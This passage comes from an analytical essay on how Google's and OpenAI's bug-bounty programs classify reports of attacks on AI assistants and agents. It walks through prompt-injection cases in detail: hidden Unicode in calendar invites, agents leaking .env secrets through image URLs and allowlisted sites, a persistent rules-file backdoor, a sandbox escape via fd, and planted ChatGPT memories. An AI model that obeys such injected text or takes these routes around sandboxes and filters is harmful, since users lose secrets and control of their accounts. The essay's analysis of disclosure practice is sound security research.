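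Google's first reason was that jailbreaks "typically impact a user's own session". From this it inferred that the effect on users is hard to assess, which is weaker than claiming there is no effect. Suppose two people persuade Gemini to write the same malware, and one deletes it while the other uses it against a hospital. A Google employee reviewing the two sessions would see identical conversations, because any harm happens later and somewhere else. Google also had trouble deciding which jailbreaks were duplicates, and it thought the number of possible jailbreaks might be infinite.

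Google's rules do not exclude case (b), although the "own session" reason, if taken literally, would wrongly do so. The criteria that Google (2023) published when it started the AI rewards already included attacks that changed a victim's account or data in their scope.

In the same criteria, Google excluded harmful uses of an AI product that other tools already make possible, such as getting an answer that is available online. This resembles Raymond Chen's before-and-after comparison. The rule alone would not exclude a jailbreak that gives its user something new and dangerous, but the "own session" reason does.

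Google acknowledged that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects" and planned to give selected researchers grants to study them, partly to find objective ways of assessing their impact. If that work succeeded, it would weaken the first reason. A year later Google still excluded jailbreaks, but the explanation that SecurityWeek quotes no longer depends on the session. Google now says that a reward program is not the right format for content-related issues.

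There is a practical argument for sending jailbreak reports through in-product feedback. Google's staff sometimes could not reproduce a report even with a clear video, because closely related models respond differently and the same prompt can produce different answers. A reviewer may not know whether a report is wrong or describes something that happens once in a hundred attempts. Feedback sent from inside the product should include the model, context and other metadata, which makes such reports easier to investigate. But this argument would also apply to a jailbreak with an obvious victim.

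*Training Data Vomit*, a self-published account, describes a report that Google closed in June 2026 as "Intended Behavior" because it lacked a clear attack scenario. The reporter had sent Gemini 1.5 million characters and believed that the response contained proprietary code and raw training logs. The reporter had written the input and run it in their own session, so the only possible victims were Google and people whose information was in the training data. If the response was genuine, the reporter had obtained data without authorization, which would meet the boundary condition. But a model can make up convincing code and logs, so Google could reasonably ask for evidence that these were real.

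### Two calendar invites

Google reached opposite decisions on two reports in which a stranger attacked Gemini through a calendar invite. In both, the hostile text ran in the recipient's session.

The security company FireTail sent Google the earlier report on September 18, 2025. It concerned ASCII smuggling, a way of hiding text from people but not from a language model. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes "tag" characters that most programs do not display. An attacker can write a sentence in these characters and paste it into an ordinary message, so that the model receives text the recipient does not see.

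In *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, FireTail researcher Viktor Markopoulos (writing as vict0ni) demonstrated this with a meeting visibly titled "Meeting." When the recipient asked Gemini about it, Gemini gave the title as "Meeting. It is optional." Markopoulos also replaced the description, link and organizer. In one test, the hidden text named Barack Obama as the sender and told Gemini not to mention the real one. The attack worked even if the recipient had not accepted the invite.

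Google took no action. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, the company replied that the attack "can only result in social engineering" and that a change would not make its users less vulnerable. In *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue*, TechRadar took this to mean that users are responsible for avoiding the attack.

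There is a good argument for Google's position. Anyone can send an invite with a false description in visible text, and people have long had to judge whether to believe it. In FireTail's demonstration, Gemini repeated a lie but did not disclose anything or change the recipient's account. The recipient still had to believe the lie and act on it. If Google removed the tag characters, an attacker could hide text in other ways, such as in a tiny font on a web page.

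However, people use an assistant partly so that they don't have to open every invite. A recipient who relied on Gemini would have no reason to check the calendar, where the details differed from those Gemini gave. Google excludes self-XSS on the grounds that no web application could prevent it, but that argument doesn't apply here, because Google could have done something about this method. Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini* reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove the hidden characters, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not.

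Under the program it announced less than three weeks after FireTail's report, Google pays up to $5,000 for attacks that help with phishing, but only if they inject HTML into a Google-branded site and Google finds them convincing. A false organizer that Gemini reads out might deceive people at least as well as a planted web page, but it does not fit that description. A researcher could try reporting it as context manipulation instead, since the invite stays in the calendar, but the hidden text seems to have changed only what Gemini said about one meeting. Microsoft would probably have declined the report too, because it treats manipulated output as a content-related issue.

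The security company Miggo reported the other attack, which became public in January 2026. Malwarebytes' *Malicious Google Calendar invites could expose private data* (2026) describes how it worked. The attacker sent the victim an invite with instructions for Gemini in the description. If the victim later asked Gemini to summarize the day's meetings, it would follow those instructions by creating a new event called "Daily Summary" and copying in the details of all the victim's meetings, including participants, locations and notes. The victim only had to ask an ordinary question about their schedule for the new event to expose these details to the attacker.

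This time, Google added new protections after Miggo notified it, according to Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) called the flaw "now-mitigated" on January 19.

| | FireTail's invite | Miggo's invite |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the hostile text | A stranger | A stranger |
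| Whose session | The recipient's | The recipient's |
| Who suffers harm | The recipient, if deceived | The recipient, whose meetings leak |
| Which boundary | None that Google recognizes | The calendar's privacy controls |
| Google's decision | No action | Added protections |

Both attacks target someone other than the attacker, so the victim condition can't explain the difference, but the boundary condition can. Miggo's attacker obtained information that the calendar's privacy settings withheld and caused Gemini to create an event in the victim's account. The attack therefore matches Google's description of data exfiltration and arguably its description of rogue actions. FireTail's attacker influenced what the victim believed, which Google seems to regard as outside any boundary it defends.

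The boundary condition is the most likely explanation for Google's two responses because they fit the categories closely, although a repair alone does not prove that Google classified Miggo's finding as a vulnerability.

The word "only" in Google's reply to FireTail is harder to defend. Hidden characters deliver instructions, and their effect depends on the tools connected to the model. In November 2025, two months after the report, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that Gemini 3 was "exceptional" at following invisible instructions. He had first reported the weakness when Google's assistant was still called Bard. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes his tests. In Antigravity, Google's program for writing software with AI agents, the same invisible characters could make an agent download and run malware. Google could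 have fixed the weakness once, in the model or its programming interface, but it had left each product that uses Gemini exposed.

### The known issues in Antigravity

Google released Antigravity on November 18, 2025. Its agents can read a developer's files, run commands and open web pages, so an injected instruction can do much more than in a chatbot. Rehberger described five flaws within about a week. He had reported several of them in May to Windsurf, whose code Google had licensed for the product.

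In one demonstration, he placed instructions in a source file and asked Antigravity to explain the file. The agent read the developer's `.env` file, where programmers often keep passwords and access keys, and sent its contents to an outside server by including them in an image's address, as in EchoLeak.

This attack passes both halves of the test. A stranger writes instructions that run in the developer's session, and the developer loses secrets that the stranger had no right to see. The attack also matches Google's description of sensitive data exfiltration. Yet Google had publicly listed the problem as a known issue, and Willison (2025) noted that reports of listed issues could not earn a reward. The list also included injections that made the agent run commands. Google said it was working on fixes.

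Google declined these reports because it considered the flaws already known, not because of either of the two conditions. It rewards the first person to report a flaw, and had applied the same rule to AI reports since 2023. Without this rule, Google might have to pay many people for one discovery, and its engineers would spend time on reports that contained nothing new. Publishing the list also warned developers about the risk and saved researchers some wasted work.

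Here, though, the rule also let Google release a product with serious flaws and then decline to reward the people who demonstrated them. Rehberger says Google began documenting the issues only after researchers started reporting them. Google may well have known about the flaws earlier, given their history in Windsurf, but outside researchers could not have learned that from the list.

The list may also have discouraged useful reports. *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes an attack that hides instructions in one-point type on a web page presented as a guide to connecting an Oracle product. When a developer gives Antigravity the page's address and asks for help, the agent tries to read the developer's `.env` file. By default, its file-reading tool can't open that file, so the agent displays the contents with a terminal command instead. It adds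 the passwords to a web address and starts a second agent, which opens the address in a browser. Antigravity restricts this browser to a list of sites, but Google had included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and record what arrives there.

PromptArmor did not report the attack because Google had said it already knew about the risk of data theft, so Google never made a decision on it. But the attack involved two mistakes that Google could fix without solving prompt injection in general. The agent could get around the file restriction with a simple command, and webhook.site was on the default list. An engineer would not learn about either mistake from a general entry about data theft.

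The attack might have been eligible. Willison understood Google's list of known issues to cover injections through the browser agent, but Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) reproduces text in which Google excludes that agent from the known issues. If so, Google had not declared PromptArmor's finding known, at least for the final step.

Mindgard, another security company, also had a dispute with Google over the list. It reported a flaw on November 19, the day after the release. To exploit it, an attacker adds a file of rules to a software project. Antigravity's system prompt tells the agent to always follow such rules. When the developer opens the project and sends any message, even "hi", the agent follows the attacker's rules and replaces a settings file that Antigravity uses for every project. Antigravity then runs the attacker's command each time it starts, even after the developer uninstalls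 and reinstalls it.

Google closed the report two days later as a known issue, with the status "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". Mindgard objected that the flaw matched neither entry on the list. The entry on running commands applied only if the developer had let the agent run some or all of them automatically. Google's instructions for developers who had switched this off were "please file a report", and Mindgard's attack worked with the setting off. Google reopened the report the same day.

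On November 25, Mindgard noticed that Google had widened the entry on data theft without telling Mindgard. The entry had mentioned leaks through Markdown, a format for displaying text and images, and Google had added "tool invocation" and other means. Mindgard thought the wider entry still did not cover its finding, because its attack installed a lasting backdoor rather than only leaking data. Researchers can fairly complain that they can't rely on a list of exclusions if the vendor changes it while their reports are open. The edit might still have been an honest correction, because Rehberger had shown a leak through a tool for opening web addresses.

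The trust boundary is harder to identify in this case. Antigravity asks developers whether they trust a project before its agent will work there, and Google could argue that anyone who trusts a malicious project has already given the project's author permission. Mindgard insisted that the rules file was a trusted source to show that its attack was not a prompt injection. That helps distinguish the attack from those on the list of known issues, but it also gives some support to the permission argument.

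The attack's effects gave Mindgard a better answer to this argument. A developer has to trust a project to use the agent at all, but trusting one project does not mean letting it control every later session. Antigravity's setting for access to files outside the project was off by default, and the attack wrote to such a file anyway. On this reading, the attacker crossed the boundary between one project and the rest of the developer's work.

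Google partly changed its decision. After Mindgard published its account, Google passed the flaw to the product team, which would decide whether a fix was needed. Google initially judged the flaw "not severe enough" for a reward but left the final decision to its reward panel. Mindgard had no final decision to report when it updated its account on December 8.

Google dismissed another Antigravity report for a different reason. Lumia Security's *The Space Race* describes an attacker who steals an authentication token on the developer's computer and then sends commands to Antigravity as if they were the developer. Google's policy excludes attacks that work only locally. This follows from the boundary condition, because a program that can already steal the token can probably delete the developer's files without Antigravity's help. Lumia answered that security software would attribute the damage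 to Antigravity, making the attack harder to detect. That helps the attacker, but it does not give them access to anything new.

### The Antigravity report that Google paid for

In January 2026, the security company Pillar Security reported a flaw in Google's Antigravity, and Google fixed it and rewarded the report. Lisichkin (2026), in *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity*, traces the flaw to the agent's tool for finding files by name. Antigravity passed the search term to a search program called `fd` without checking it. If the term began with a hyphen, `fd` treated it as an option instead of a name, so the search term `-Xsh` made `fd` run every file it found as a script.

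The attack required the agent to create a file containing the attacker's commands, which Antigravity allowed, and then search for that file using the malicious term. In Pillar's demonstration, this opened the computer's calculator.

The attack also worked in Secure Mode, which CyberScoop describes as Google's highest security setting for its agents. In this mode, Antigravity is supposed to run all commands in a sandbox, limit network access and prevent changes outside the project. But it applied these restrictions only to terminal commands. It treated the file search as one of its own tools and ran it before the checks.

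Pillar reported the flaw on January 7. Google accepted the report on January 24, fixed the flaw by February 28 and awarded a bounty on March 26.

Pillar's demonstration used direct prompt injection. The researchers typed the hostile text into their own session and ran a program on their own computer, so there was no victim. Google would have rejected the report if it had strictly applied its "own session" reason. Pillar's article adds that an attacker could hide the same instructions in a comment in a public source file, which would harm any developer who opened that file with Antigravity. Google may have taken this obvious next step into account.

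The boundary condition explains the award better. Pillar showed that injected text could run commands freely in Secure Mode, where a developer has reason to expect that it can't. A developer who lets the agent decide which commands to run has no such assurance. This is consistent with Google's list, where Google accepted code execution as a known issue in the permissive settings but asked for reports about the strict one. In March 2026, ndevtk still quoted that request in *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* when discussing another way for an Antigravity agent to run code.

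Two other explanations are possible. Google had not listed Pillar's flaw as a known issue, so the rule on known issues did not exclude the report. The flaw was also an ordinary programming error, which Google could fix by checking the search term or by marking where `fd`'s options end. Neither fix requires a model that can distinguish instructions from data, and a company might prefer to pay for flaws it can fix completely. Pillar's report had all of these advantages, so the award does not show which of them Google considered necessary.

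Mindgard's report is the best comparison with Pillar's, because both attacks worked with automatic commands switched off and ended with the attacker's code running on the developer's computer. Mindgard's code also ran again every time Antigravity started, which Pillar did not demonstrate. Google nevertheless called Mindgard's flaw intended behavior at first, while it accepted Pillar's in 17 days. Google may have recognized a broken boundary more readily in Pillar's case because that attack relied on a search tool that was never supposed to run programs, whereas Mindgard's relied on a rules file that Antigravity was designed to obey.

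## OpenAI: two bounty programs and a memory flaw that changed category

In October 2025, Google merged its rewards for AI security flaws and abuse risks into one table. OpenAI instead uses separate programs. It had run a Security Bug Bounty since April 2023, and on March 25, 2026, it added a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). A researcher who makes ChatGPT leak another person's mail now has to work out which program covers the leak.

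### What the security program excludes

OpenAI runs its security bounty program on Bugcrowd, a platform that handles bounty reports for many companies. The November 2025 rules excluded issues with the content of prompts and responses unless they had an "additional directly verifiable security impact" on a service in the program. This exclusion dates from the program's launch, when TechTarget quoted much the same wording.

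OpenAI's examples include getting the model to say bad things "to you", explain to you how to do bad things, and write malicious code "for you". These are self-jailbreaks, because the person who receives the output is the person who asked for it. But OpenAI's stated reason is that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often require substantial research. It does not cite the lack of a victim as a reason. Taken literally, this reasoning would also exclude an attack with an obvious victim if engineers could stop it only by changing the model.

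OpenAI is more exact about its Python sandbox. Running code there is an intended feature of ChatGPT and doesn't qualify for a bounty. Anyone who claims to have escaped the sandbox must include the output of a command that identifies the operating system. If that output shows a particular Linux kernel from 2016, the code is still running inside the sandbox. A similar published check might have shortened Microsoft's dispute with John Russell over the commands he ran in Copilot's Linux environment.

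In its policy on CVE identifiers, OpenAI (2025) describes security vulnerabilities as technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. It excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", such as jailbreaks and hallucinations. OpenAI generally assigns identifiers only to flaws in software it distributes, not to flaws on its servers, so a missing identifier doesn't mean that OpenAI rejected a report.

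### How OpenAI divides reports

OpenAI directs researchers to the security program for issues "that allow users to access features, data, or functionalities beyond authorized permissions", which is almost exactly the trust-boundary condition.

The safety program's list begins with third-party prompt injection, in which an attacker's text hijacks "a victim's agent," such as ChatGPT Agent or OpenAI's browser, and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. This is the victim condition, worded so that the session's owner can be the victim.

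Broadly, OpenAI treats a report as a security issue if it meets the boundary condition and rewards it as a safety issue if it meets the victim condition. The table applies these conditions to the three attacks on the earlier mail assistant, as if it were an OpenAI product, and to three other kinds of report mentioned in OpenAI's announcement. The classifications for the mail assistant are an interpretation.

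| Report | Program | What seems to decide it |
|---|---|---|
| A user gets a forbidden letter in their own session | Neither | No victim and no new access |
| A stranger's email makes the agent forward the user's mail | Safety | The user is a victim |
| A user gets the assistant to open a colleague's mailbox | Security | The user lacked permission |
| A user turns on a feature they may not use | Security | The user lacked permission |
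| A banned user evades the ban | Safety | OpenAI lists it, though it has no individual victim |
| A user makes the model reveal proprietary information about its reasoning | Safety | OpenAI loses something |

The stranger's email also meets the boundary condition, but OpenAI seems to define access more narrowly. The user has allowed the agent to read mail and send messages, so every permission check succeeds, and the stranger never logs in to anything. In the case of the colleague's mailbox, an engineer can identify a check that should have stopped the user. Microsoft doesn't make this distinction. It rated EchoLeak, which also used a stranger's email, as a critical vulnerability, whereas a similar attack on a ChatGPT agent appears to belong in OpenAI's safety program.

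Ban evasion is harder to classify. A banned user who gets back in has access that OpenAI refused them, so the report could go to the security program under OpenAI's sentence about permissions. The people this user might defraud or harass are potential victims, but nobody can identify them when the report arrives. OpenAI also accepts reports of users bypassing its controls on automated use or manipulating the signals it uses to decide which accounts to trust. It may group these reports with ban evasion because the same staff deal with abusive accounts. OpenAI says its safety and security teams both review submissions and may move them between the programs according to "scope and ownership". Ownership presumably means responsibility for the affected part of the product.

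OpenAI comes close to rewarding a self-jailbreak when it pays for reports of leaked reasoning. Someone can earn the reward by prompting the model in their own session, without harming any other user, because OpenAI wants the information kept private. Microsoft, by contrast, pays nothing for an extracted system prompt.

Other jailbreaks are out of scope, except in private campaigns such as the one in which OpenAI (2026) offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards. But in announcing the safety program, OpenAI excludes content-policy bypasses "without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", such as those that produce rude language or information easily found with a search engine. Researchers could infer that a jailbreak with demonstrable impact might qualify. OpenAI also considers rewarding flaws outside its list, case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and have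 "actionable, discrete remediation steps", a condition that reflects the old argument about discrete bugs.

### The 50 percent rule

OpenAI counts an attack as third-party prompt injection only if it works at least 50 percent of the time. This threshold makes reports easier to reproduce. A model can respond differently to the same text, which had made some reports to Google hard to reproduce. The threshold also makes repairs easier to test, because if an attack that worked half the time fails twenty times in a row after a repair, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

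But an attacker does not need such a high success rate. An injection that works once in ten attempts would compromise about 100 people if 1,000 people's agents read it. An attacker targeting one person could send seven emails and, if the attempts are independent, have about a 52 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁷) that at least one succeeds. OpenAI could therefore turn down a report of an attack that would probably succeed against a chosen victim within a day. Its separate entry for other harmful agent actions sets no minimum success rate and requires "plausible and material harm", but it covers only actions not already on the list.

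OpenAI's announcement does not say how many times a researcher must try the attack, which affects who passes. An attack that works 30 percent of the time has about a 35 percent chance of succeeding at least twice in four attempts, but only about a 5 percent chance of succeeding at least ten times in twenty. A researcher who stops early can therefore report a success rate that OpenAI's staff will not reproduce.

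The security program's rules set no comparable threshold, although OpenAI may adjust a report's priority for likelihood as well as impact. Researchers may use only their own accounts and must stop if they encounter other people's data. The safety program follows the same rules with some additions, so a researcher normally has to play both attacker and victim to demonstrate harm.

### What the choice of program is worth

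SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives $7,500 as the highest safety reward. To earn it, a report must describe a severe, consistently reproducible issue and recommend clear steps or mitigations. When the program opened, this reward was comparable to an ordinary security reward. In November 2025, OpenAI listed a usual range of $200 to $6,500 for security flaws, with more for exceptional ones.

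The two programs diverged on November 2, 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that a critical flaw in a core product can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. An exceptional one can earn up to $100,000, or up to $172,000 with bonuses for, among other things, report quality and loyalty.

OpenAI published hypothetical examples of how the new rewards are calculated. According to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*, the reward for taking over a ChatGPT account with one click would rise from $6,500 to $51,577. Centrum.cz's *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí* reports another example, in which a flaw that exposes other people's conversations could earn $171,925. If the safety program's maximum reward hasn't changed, a prompt injection that exposes conversations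 could earn at most a small fraction of that. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI may have meant a flaw that exposes many accounts at once. Still, researchers now have a strong reason to describe an injection as unauthorized access, and OpenAI can greatly change their reward by moving a report from one program to the other.

### False memories, then stolen conversations

Two years before the safety program existed, OpenAI had to classify an attack on ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI introduced the memory feature in February 2024 so that ChatGPT could store facts about a user and use them in later conversations. The model saves a fact by calling an internal tool named "bio", and ChatGPT adds the saved facts to the model's instructions at the start of each new conversation.

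Johann Rehberger tested whether a stranger could write to this memory. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* describes the three routes he tried. In one, he put instructions in a Google document. When the user referred to the document in a chat, ChatGPT saved each bullet point as a memory and used it in later conversations. Instructions in an uploaded image also worked. Rehberger could plant dozens of false memories at once or have ChatGPT delete all the real ones.

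Web pages were less reliable. ChatGPT read Rehberger's instructions but at first refused to save anything. He then combined a request for a picture with a request for a new memory, which worked two or three times. Instructions triggered by a particular word from the user also worked occasionally. He concluded that OpenAI was relying on the model to resist and had no fixed rule to stop it from using its tools after reading untrusted text.

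Rehberger reported the problem in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue". He objected that the attack damaged the integrity of data in the user's profile and had nothing to do with model safety. He also asked OpenAI to explain its decision, but it does not seem to have published an explanation.

In June he sent OpenAI a demonstration with a more serious result. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how a user of the macOS app had ChatGPT open a malicious web page, which planted a memory. The memory contained an instruction to add an invisible image to every reply, and the image sent the user's messages to Rehberger's server by the same method as EchoLeak. Schneier on Security's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (2024) notes that the server received everything the user typed and ChatGPT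 answered, word for word. Because the instruction was in memory, the theft continued in new conversations.

| | May 2024 report | June 2024 report |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the hostile text | A stranger | A stranger |
| Whose session | The user's | The user's, including later conversations |
| Who suffers harm | The user, whose memory contains false entries | The user, whose conversations leak |
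| Which boundary | None that OpenAI recognized | The one keeping private conversations from outsiders |
| OpenAI's decision | Closed as a safety issue | Fixed the leak through images in the macOS app |

The two reports relied on the same weakness in ChatGPT's memory. Rehberger had already reported the leak through images in April 2023, and that December OpenAI introduced a check called `url_safe`, which decides whether ChatGPT may display a link or an image. But the web version ran this check in the user's browser, and the iPhone app did not have it. After Rehberger warned about the gap, OpenAI released its Android and macOS apps with the same flaw. By May 2024, OpenAI had received reports of both the memory weakness and the image leak.

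In June, Rehberger added a demonstration of the two weaknesses combined. The combination was more dangerous than either alone, because the earlier image attack leaked data from one conversation, while the planted memory affected all later ones. The victim condition can't explain why OpenAI acted on one report and not the other, since a stranger attacked a user in both. The boundary condition can explain it if reading the user's data counts as crossing a boundary and writing to it counts as something less.

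That distinction is partly justified. By itself, a false memory changes only what ChatGPT says, which Microsoft would call a content-related issue. ChatGPT also displayed a "Memory updated" notice, and the user could inspect and delete the entry. A model sometimes saves useless memories without any attacker, so a reviewer might have seen the attack as causing an ordinary mistake.

But a memory is also stored data in a user's account. If a stranger could edit or delete a customer's records in a conventional web service, its owner would be unlikely to call that a content issue. Google has since begun to reward reports of lasting manipulation of a victim's AI context, and OpenAI's own 2025 description of a security vulnerability includes integrity. In Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, Rehberger used the same weakness to stop ChatGPT from working for a user across sessions,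 an attack on availability.

The argument that such issues are not discrete bugs is also weak here. Rehberger recommended that ChatGPT stop calling tools automatically once untrusted text enters a conversation, or ask the user before calling them. Engineers could build either rule into the software around the model without having to make the model better at recognizing attacks. Users would lose some convenience, because they would have to confirm the memories they wanted saved.

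In September 2024, OpenAI fixed the image leak with version 1.2024.247 of its macOS app. According to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024), OpenAI had extended the memory feature to Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users at the start of that month. Rehberger pointed out that a website or document could still plant memories. OpenAI had acted on the attack as a whole, but had not fixed the part it first classified as a safety issue.

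OpenAI might classify the May report differently today. The attack hijacks a victim's assistant and makes it do something arguably harmful, so it could qualify for a reward under the safety program. The Google document version might well pass the 50 percent rule, but the web page version probably would not, because it worked only a few times.

### Tenable's attacks through web pages and search

By the end of 2024, the security company Tenable had found another way to reach ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT used a separate model, SearchGPT, to read web pages, and SearchGPT had no access to the user's memories or conversation. OpenAI had in effect put a trust boundary between web content and the user's private data, so a page that took control of SearchGPT should not have been able to steal that data.

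OpenAI had restricted how much of the user's information SearchGPT could read. Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, explains how the researchers got around that restriction. An attacker leaves a blog comment containing instructions, and a user asks ChatGPT to summarize the post. SearchGPT reads the comment, follows its instructions and ends its summary with new instructions for ChatGPT. ChatGPT treats the summary as part of its own conversation, so when the user sends another message, it follows those instructions with full access to the user's information.

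Tenable used a display bug to hide the strange instructions at the end of a summary, which the user might otherwise have noticed. When ChatGPT showed a block of code, it left out everything after the first word on the opening line, though the model could still read that text.

To get the data out, Tenable had to pass the `url_safe` check, which always accepted addresses at bing.com. Bing's search results use bing.com links that redirect to other sites. An attacker can't alter such a link to carry a password or a name, so Tenable had Bing index a separate page for every letter of the alphabet. To send the word "Hello", ChatGPT displayed the links for H, E, L, L and O in turn, and the attacker's server recorded the order.

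SearchGPT could also get ChatGPT to save a new memory. Tenable used this to make ChatGPT leak private information in every later response, much as Rehberger had done. In another demonstration, the user did not have to name a page. The researchers built a website with humorous information about their team, the "LLM Ninjas", and showed hostile instructions only to SearchGPT. When someone asked ChatGPT about the team, it found the site and followed them.

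In all of these attacks, a stranger's text ran in the session of a user who had asked for a summary or an answer. The memory attack could expose that user's private information. It also fits the security program better than Rehberger's first report did, because OpenAI had deliberately denied SearchGPT access to memories and the attacker got around that restriction. OpenAI has not published a classification of Tenable's reports, so the clearest evidence of its view is how it handled them.

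| Finding | First contact | OpenAI's response | Outcome in Tenable's advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| `url_safe` bypass through Bing | December 10, 2024 | Acknowledged the report the same day | No solution |
| Memories planted through SearchGPT | December 23, 2024 | Referred Tenable to Bugcrowd, then took the report by email | No solution |
| Prompt submitted by a link | April 15, 2025 | Released a fix that failed, then another | Fixed by July 11, 2025 |

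When Tenable first contacted OpenAI about the memory flaw, an automatic reply sent the company to Bugcrowd, according to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*. Tenable answered that it could not use the platform, and OpenAI replied that it could help only through the bounty program. Tenable does not explain why it could not use Bugcrowd. One possible reason is that the program requires researchers to keep their findings confidential until OpenAI authorizes their release, while Tenable sets its own publication dates. Later that day, an OpenAI staff member confirmed that Tenable was writing to the right address, and Tenable sent the full report. OpenAI added another person to the conversation on January 3, 2025. Tenable then asked for updates six times up to March 16, and its timeline contains no reply.

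Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* lists five requests for an update on the Bing links between January 12 and March 4, 2025, again with no reply. Tenable also credits Rehberger, who had presented similar research at Black Hat Europe in 2024. Tenable learned of his work only after sending its own report.

OpenAI responded much faster to the flaw involving links. ChatGPT accepted a prompt as part of a web address and submitted it automatically, so a stranger could send someone a link that started a conversation with the stranger's text. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* records that OpenAI began releasing a fix within a week, first to 1 percent of users and then to everyone. On May 6, 2025, Tenable found that the attack still worked, and two days later OpenAI asked Tenable for ideas. OpenAI eventually used a browser header that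 shows whether a request came from another website, so ChatGPT can avoid submitting such a prompt automatically.

The link may have received more attention than the memory attack because Tenable rated the link High and rated the memory attack and the Bing bypass Medium. Whether a flaw could be fixed without changing the model may have mattered less. A developer can fix the link that way by changing when the page submits a prompt, but OpenAI could also have fixed the Bing bypass that way by no longer accepting bing.com's redirecting links, and Tenable heard nothing about that flaw either.

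Those two ratings may be too low for the attacks as a whole. In Express Computer's *Seven Critical Vulnerabilities Open ChatGPT to Data Theft and Hijacking*, Tenable's Moshe Bernstein said the flaws seem small individually but together form a complete attack chain. A way around `url_safe` harms nobody until an injection uses it, and SearchGPT has no private data for an injection to steal. If someone reported the flaws one at a time, a reviewer who applied the victim and boundary conditions to each could reasonably reject them all.

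### What OpenAI has fixed since

When Tenable published its seven findings in November 2025, OpenAI had fixed only some of them. The researchers worked mostly with GPT-4o but repeated several attacks on GPT-5. They demonstrated the attacks through blog comments and search results on both models, but the memory attack only on GPT-4o. Tenable's advisories on the memory attack and the Bing links still list no solution, but both advisories' timelines end in March 2025, so they are weak evidence about ChatGPT today.

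Later research suggests that planting memories remained possible for some time. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the user shares a malicious file with ChatGPT, which saves the attacker's instructions to memory and then leaks sensitive data before answering each question.

OpenAI has continued to close routes through which data can leak. TechRadar's *OpenAI patches flaw allowing silent data leakage from ChatGPT conversations* describes an attack, found by Check Point Research, in which an injected prompt hid a user's data in domain name lookups. OpenAI patched this on February 20, 2026. Like the fix for the macOS app, the patch closed one particular leak, and an attacker could still look for another with a new injection. Closing leaks still helps because it limits the damage, as David C advised.

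Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026) describes an October 2026 attack on ChatGPT in which the hostile text was ordinary code. The security company Parameter created a conversation that contained a web preview and a mathematical element, then shared it by link. ChatGPT displayed the mathematics with a component called MathLive, whose on-screen keyboard accepted messages from other windows without properly checking their origin. Parameter used this flaw to run JavaScript in the session of anyone who opened the link. The script could read that person's private chats and act from their account.

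Parameter reported the flaw on October 18. Three days later OpenAI raised the flaw's priority from P2 to P1, and by October 26 it had blocked the attack in the web version. It paid Parameter $5,000, which Simon Willison thought might be low. OpenAI has since promised to make up the difference on rewards from the 30 days before its November announcement, so Parameter may receive more.

Parameter's attack causes much the same loss as the one in Rehberger's June report, and in both cases a stranger's text used the victim's own permissions. The script could read the chats without any permission check failing, because its requests would have looked to ChatGPT's servers like the account owner's. OpenAI still treated Parameter's attack as a security flaw from the start, so its narrow idea of unauthorized access does not fully explain which attacks it counts as security issues. The clearest difference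 between the two cases is that MathLive's developers could identify a missing check and add it, which they did on October 31.

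## Links that put an attacker's prompt into the victim's own session

Parameter's attack on ChatGPT combined a link with JavaScript and a component that lacked a check. An attacker can also take over someone's session with a link that contains only ordinary sentences, because several AI assistants accept a prompt in a web address. Microsoft's February 2026 study *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button* lists Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok among them.

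The feature has legitimate uses, such as a help-page button that opens an assistant with a question already filled in. But anyone can write such a link, and the person who clicks it is often already signed in. *Reprompt* (2026), by the data security company Varonis, explains that Copilot treated a prompt in the URL as if the user had typed it and pressed Enter.

This makes the attack hard to classify. The prompt arrives as the user's own input, as in direct prompt injection, but an attacker wrote it, as in indirect injection. Copilot's servers receive a request from the victim's account with the victim's permissions. David C's rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text would limit the damage, but only if the software tracks which prompts came from links.

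### How a self-jailbreak becomes an attack

Copilot had two safeguards against sending a user's data to an outside server. It usually refused to open a web address without a good reason, and it could remove sensitive data from the request. Varonis found a way to give Copilot a reason it accepted, and discovered that the data removal applied only to the first request. In one test, Copilot removed a secret phrase from the first request but sent it in full in the second.

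If a researcher had reported only that test, a reviewer would be right to call it a self-jailbreak. The researcher typed the prompt in their own session and sent their own phrase to their own server, which they could have done with a browser, and nobody lost anything. Microsoft's bounty terms would typically exclude such a report, and Raymond Chen's before-and-after comparison leads to the same conclusion.

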